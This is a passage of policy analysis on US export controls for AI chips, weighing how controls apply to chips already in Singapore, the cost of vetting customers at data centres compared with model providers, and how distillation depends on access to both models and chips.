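BIS can reply that it is licensing the chips and only asking how people will use them, which has long been part of export controls. The regulations also count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. This argument seems convincing for a new shipment, because the supplier is exporting a physical object and BIS can attach conditions to its use. It is less convincing for chips that have been in Singapore for three years. If their owner needs a licence to take on a new customer, BIS comes very close to regulating the rental itself.

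A court could therefore uphold the controls on new chips but reject at least some of the controls on existing data centres. That would leave a substantial gap, because Chinese companies could keep using the chips already abroad until they wore out or became obsolete.

### Renting chips compared with buying answers

Checking customers is more practical for a data centre than for a company that sells access to a model, because far fewer customers rent chips on this scale. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13.3 million a year. If a data centre has 40 customers of roughly that size and spends 20 hours investigating each one, it needs 800 hours in total. The model provider in the earlier example needed 6,950 hours just for quick reviews of flagged accounts.

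The data centre operator can also spend more time and money on each customer. It can visit an office, call previous suppliers and read audited accounts, which wouldn't make sense for a $20 subscription. These checks would catch many shell companies, although Fist's objection about customers who can afford good fakes still applies.

A data centre operator usually sees much less of what its customers are doing than a model provider does, because it has no prompts to compare. A company designing drugs and one training a chatbot might look much the same to it. The operator therefore depends more on contracts and ownership papers, so a forged document does more damage.

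Late detection also does more harm with rented chips than with model access. A customer who loses access to Claude keeps only the answers already received, but a company that has finished training a model on rented chips can download it and keep using it after the data centre closes the account. Checking customers beforehand is therefore especially important for chip rental, while model providers can do more by monitoring accounts in use.

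Distillation requires access to both models and chips, because a laboratory that has collected millions of answers still needs chips to train a model on them. The November rule could make a large project harder if the laboratory doesn't have enough chips in China. It would do little about small projects. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Qwen on 10,750 examples, which would have needed far fewer than 758 H100s.
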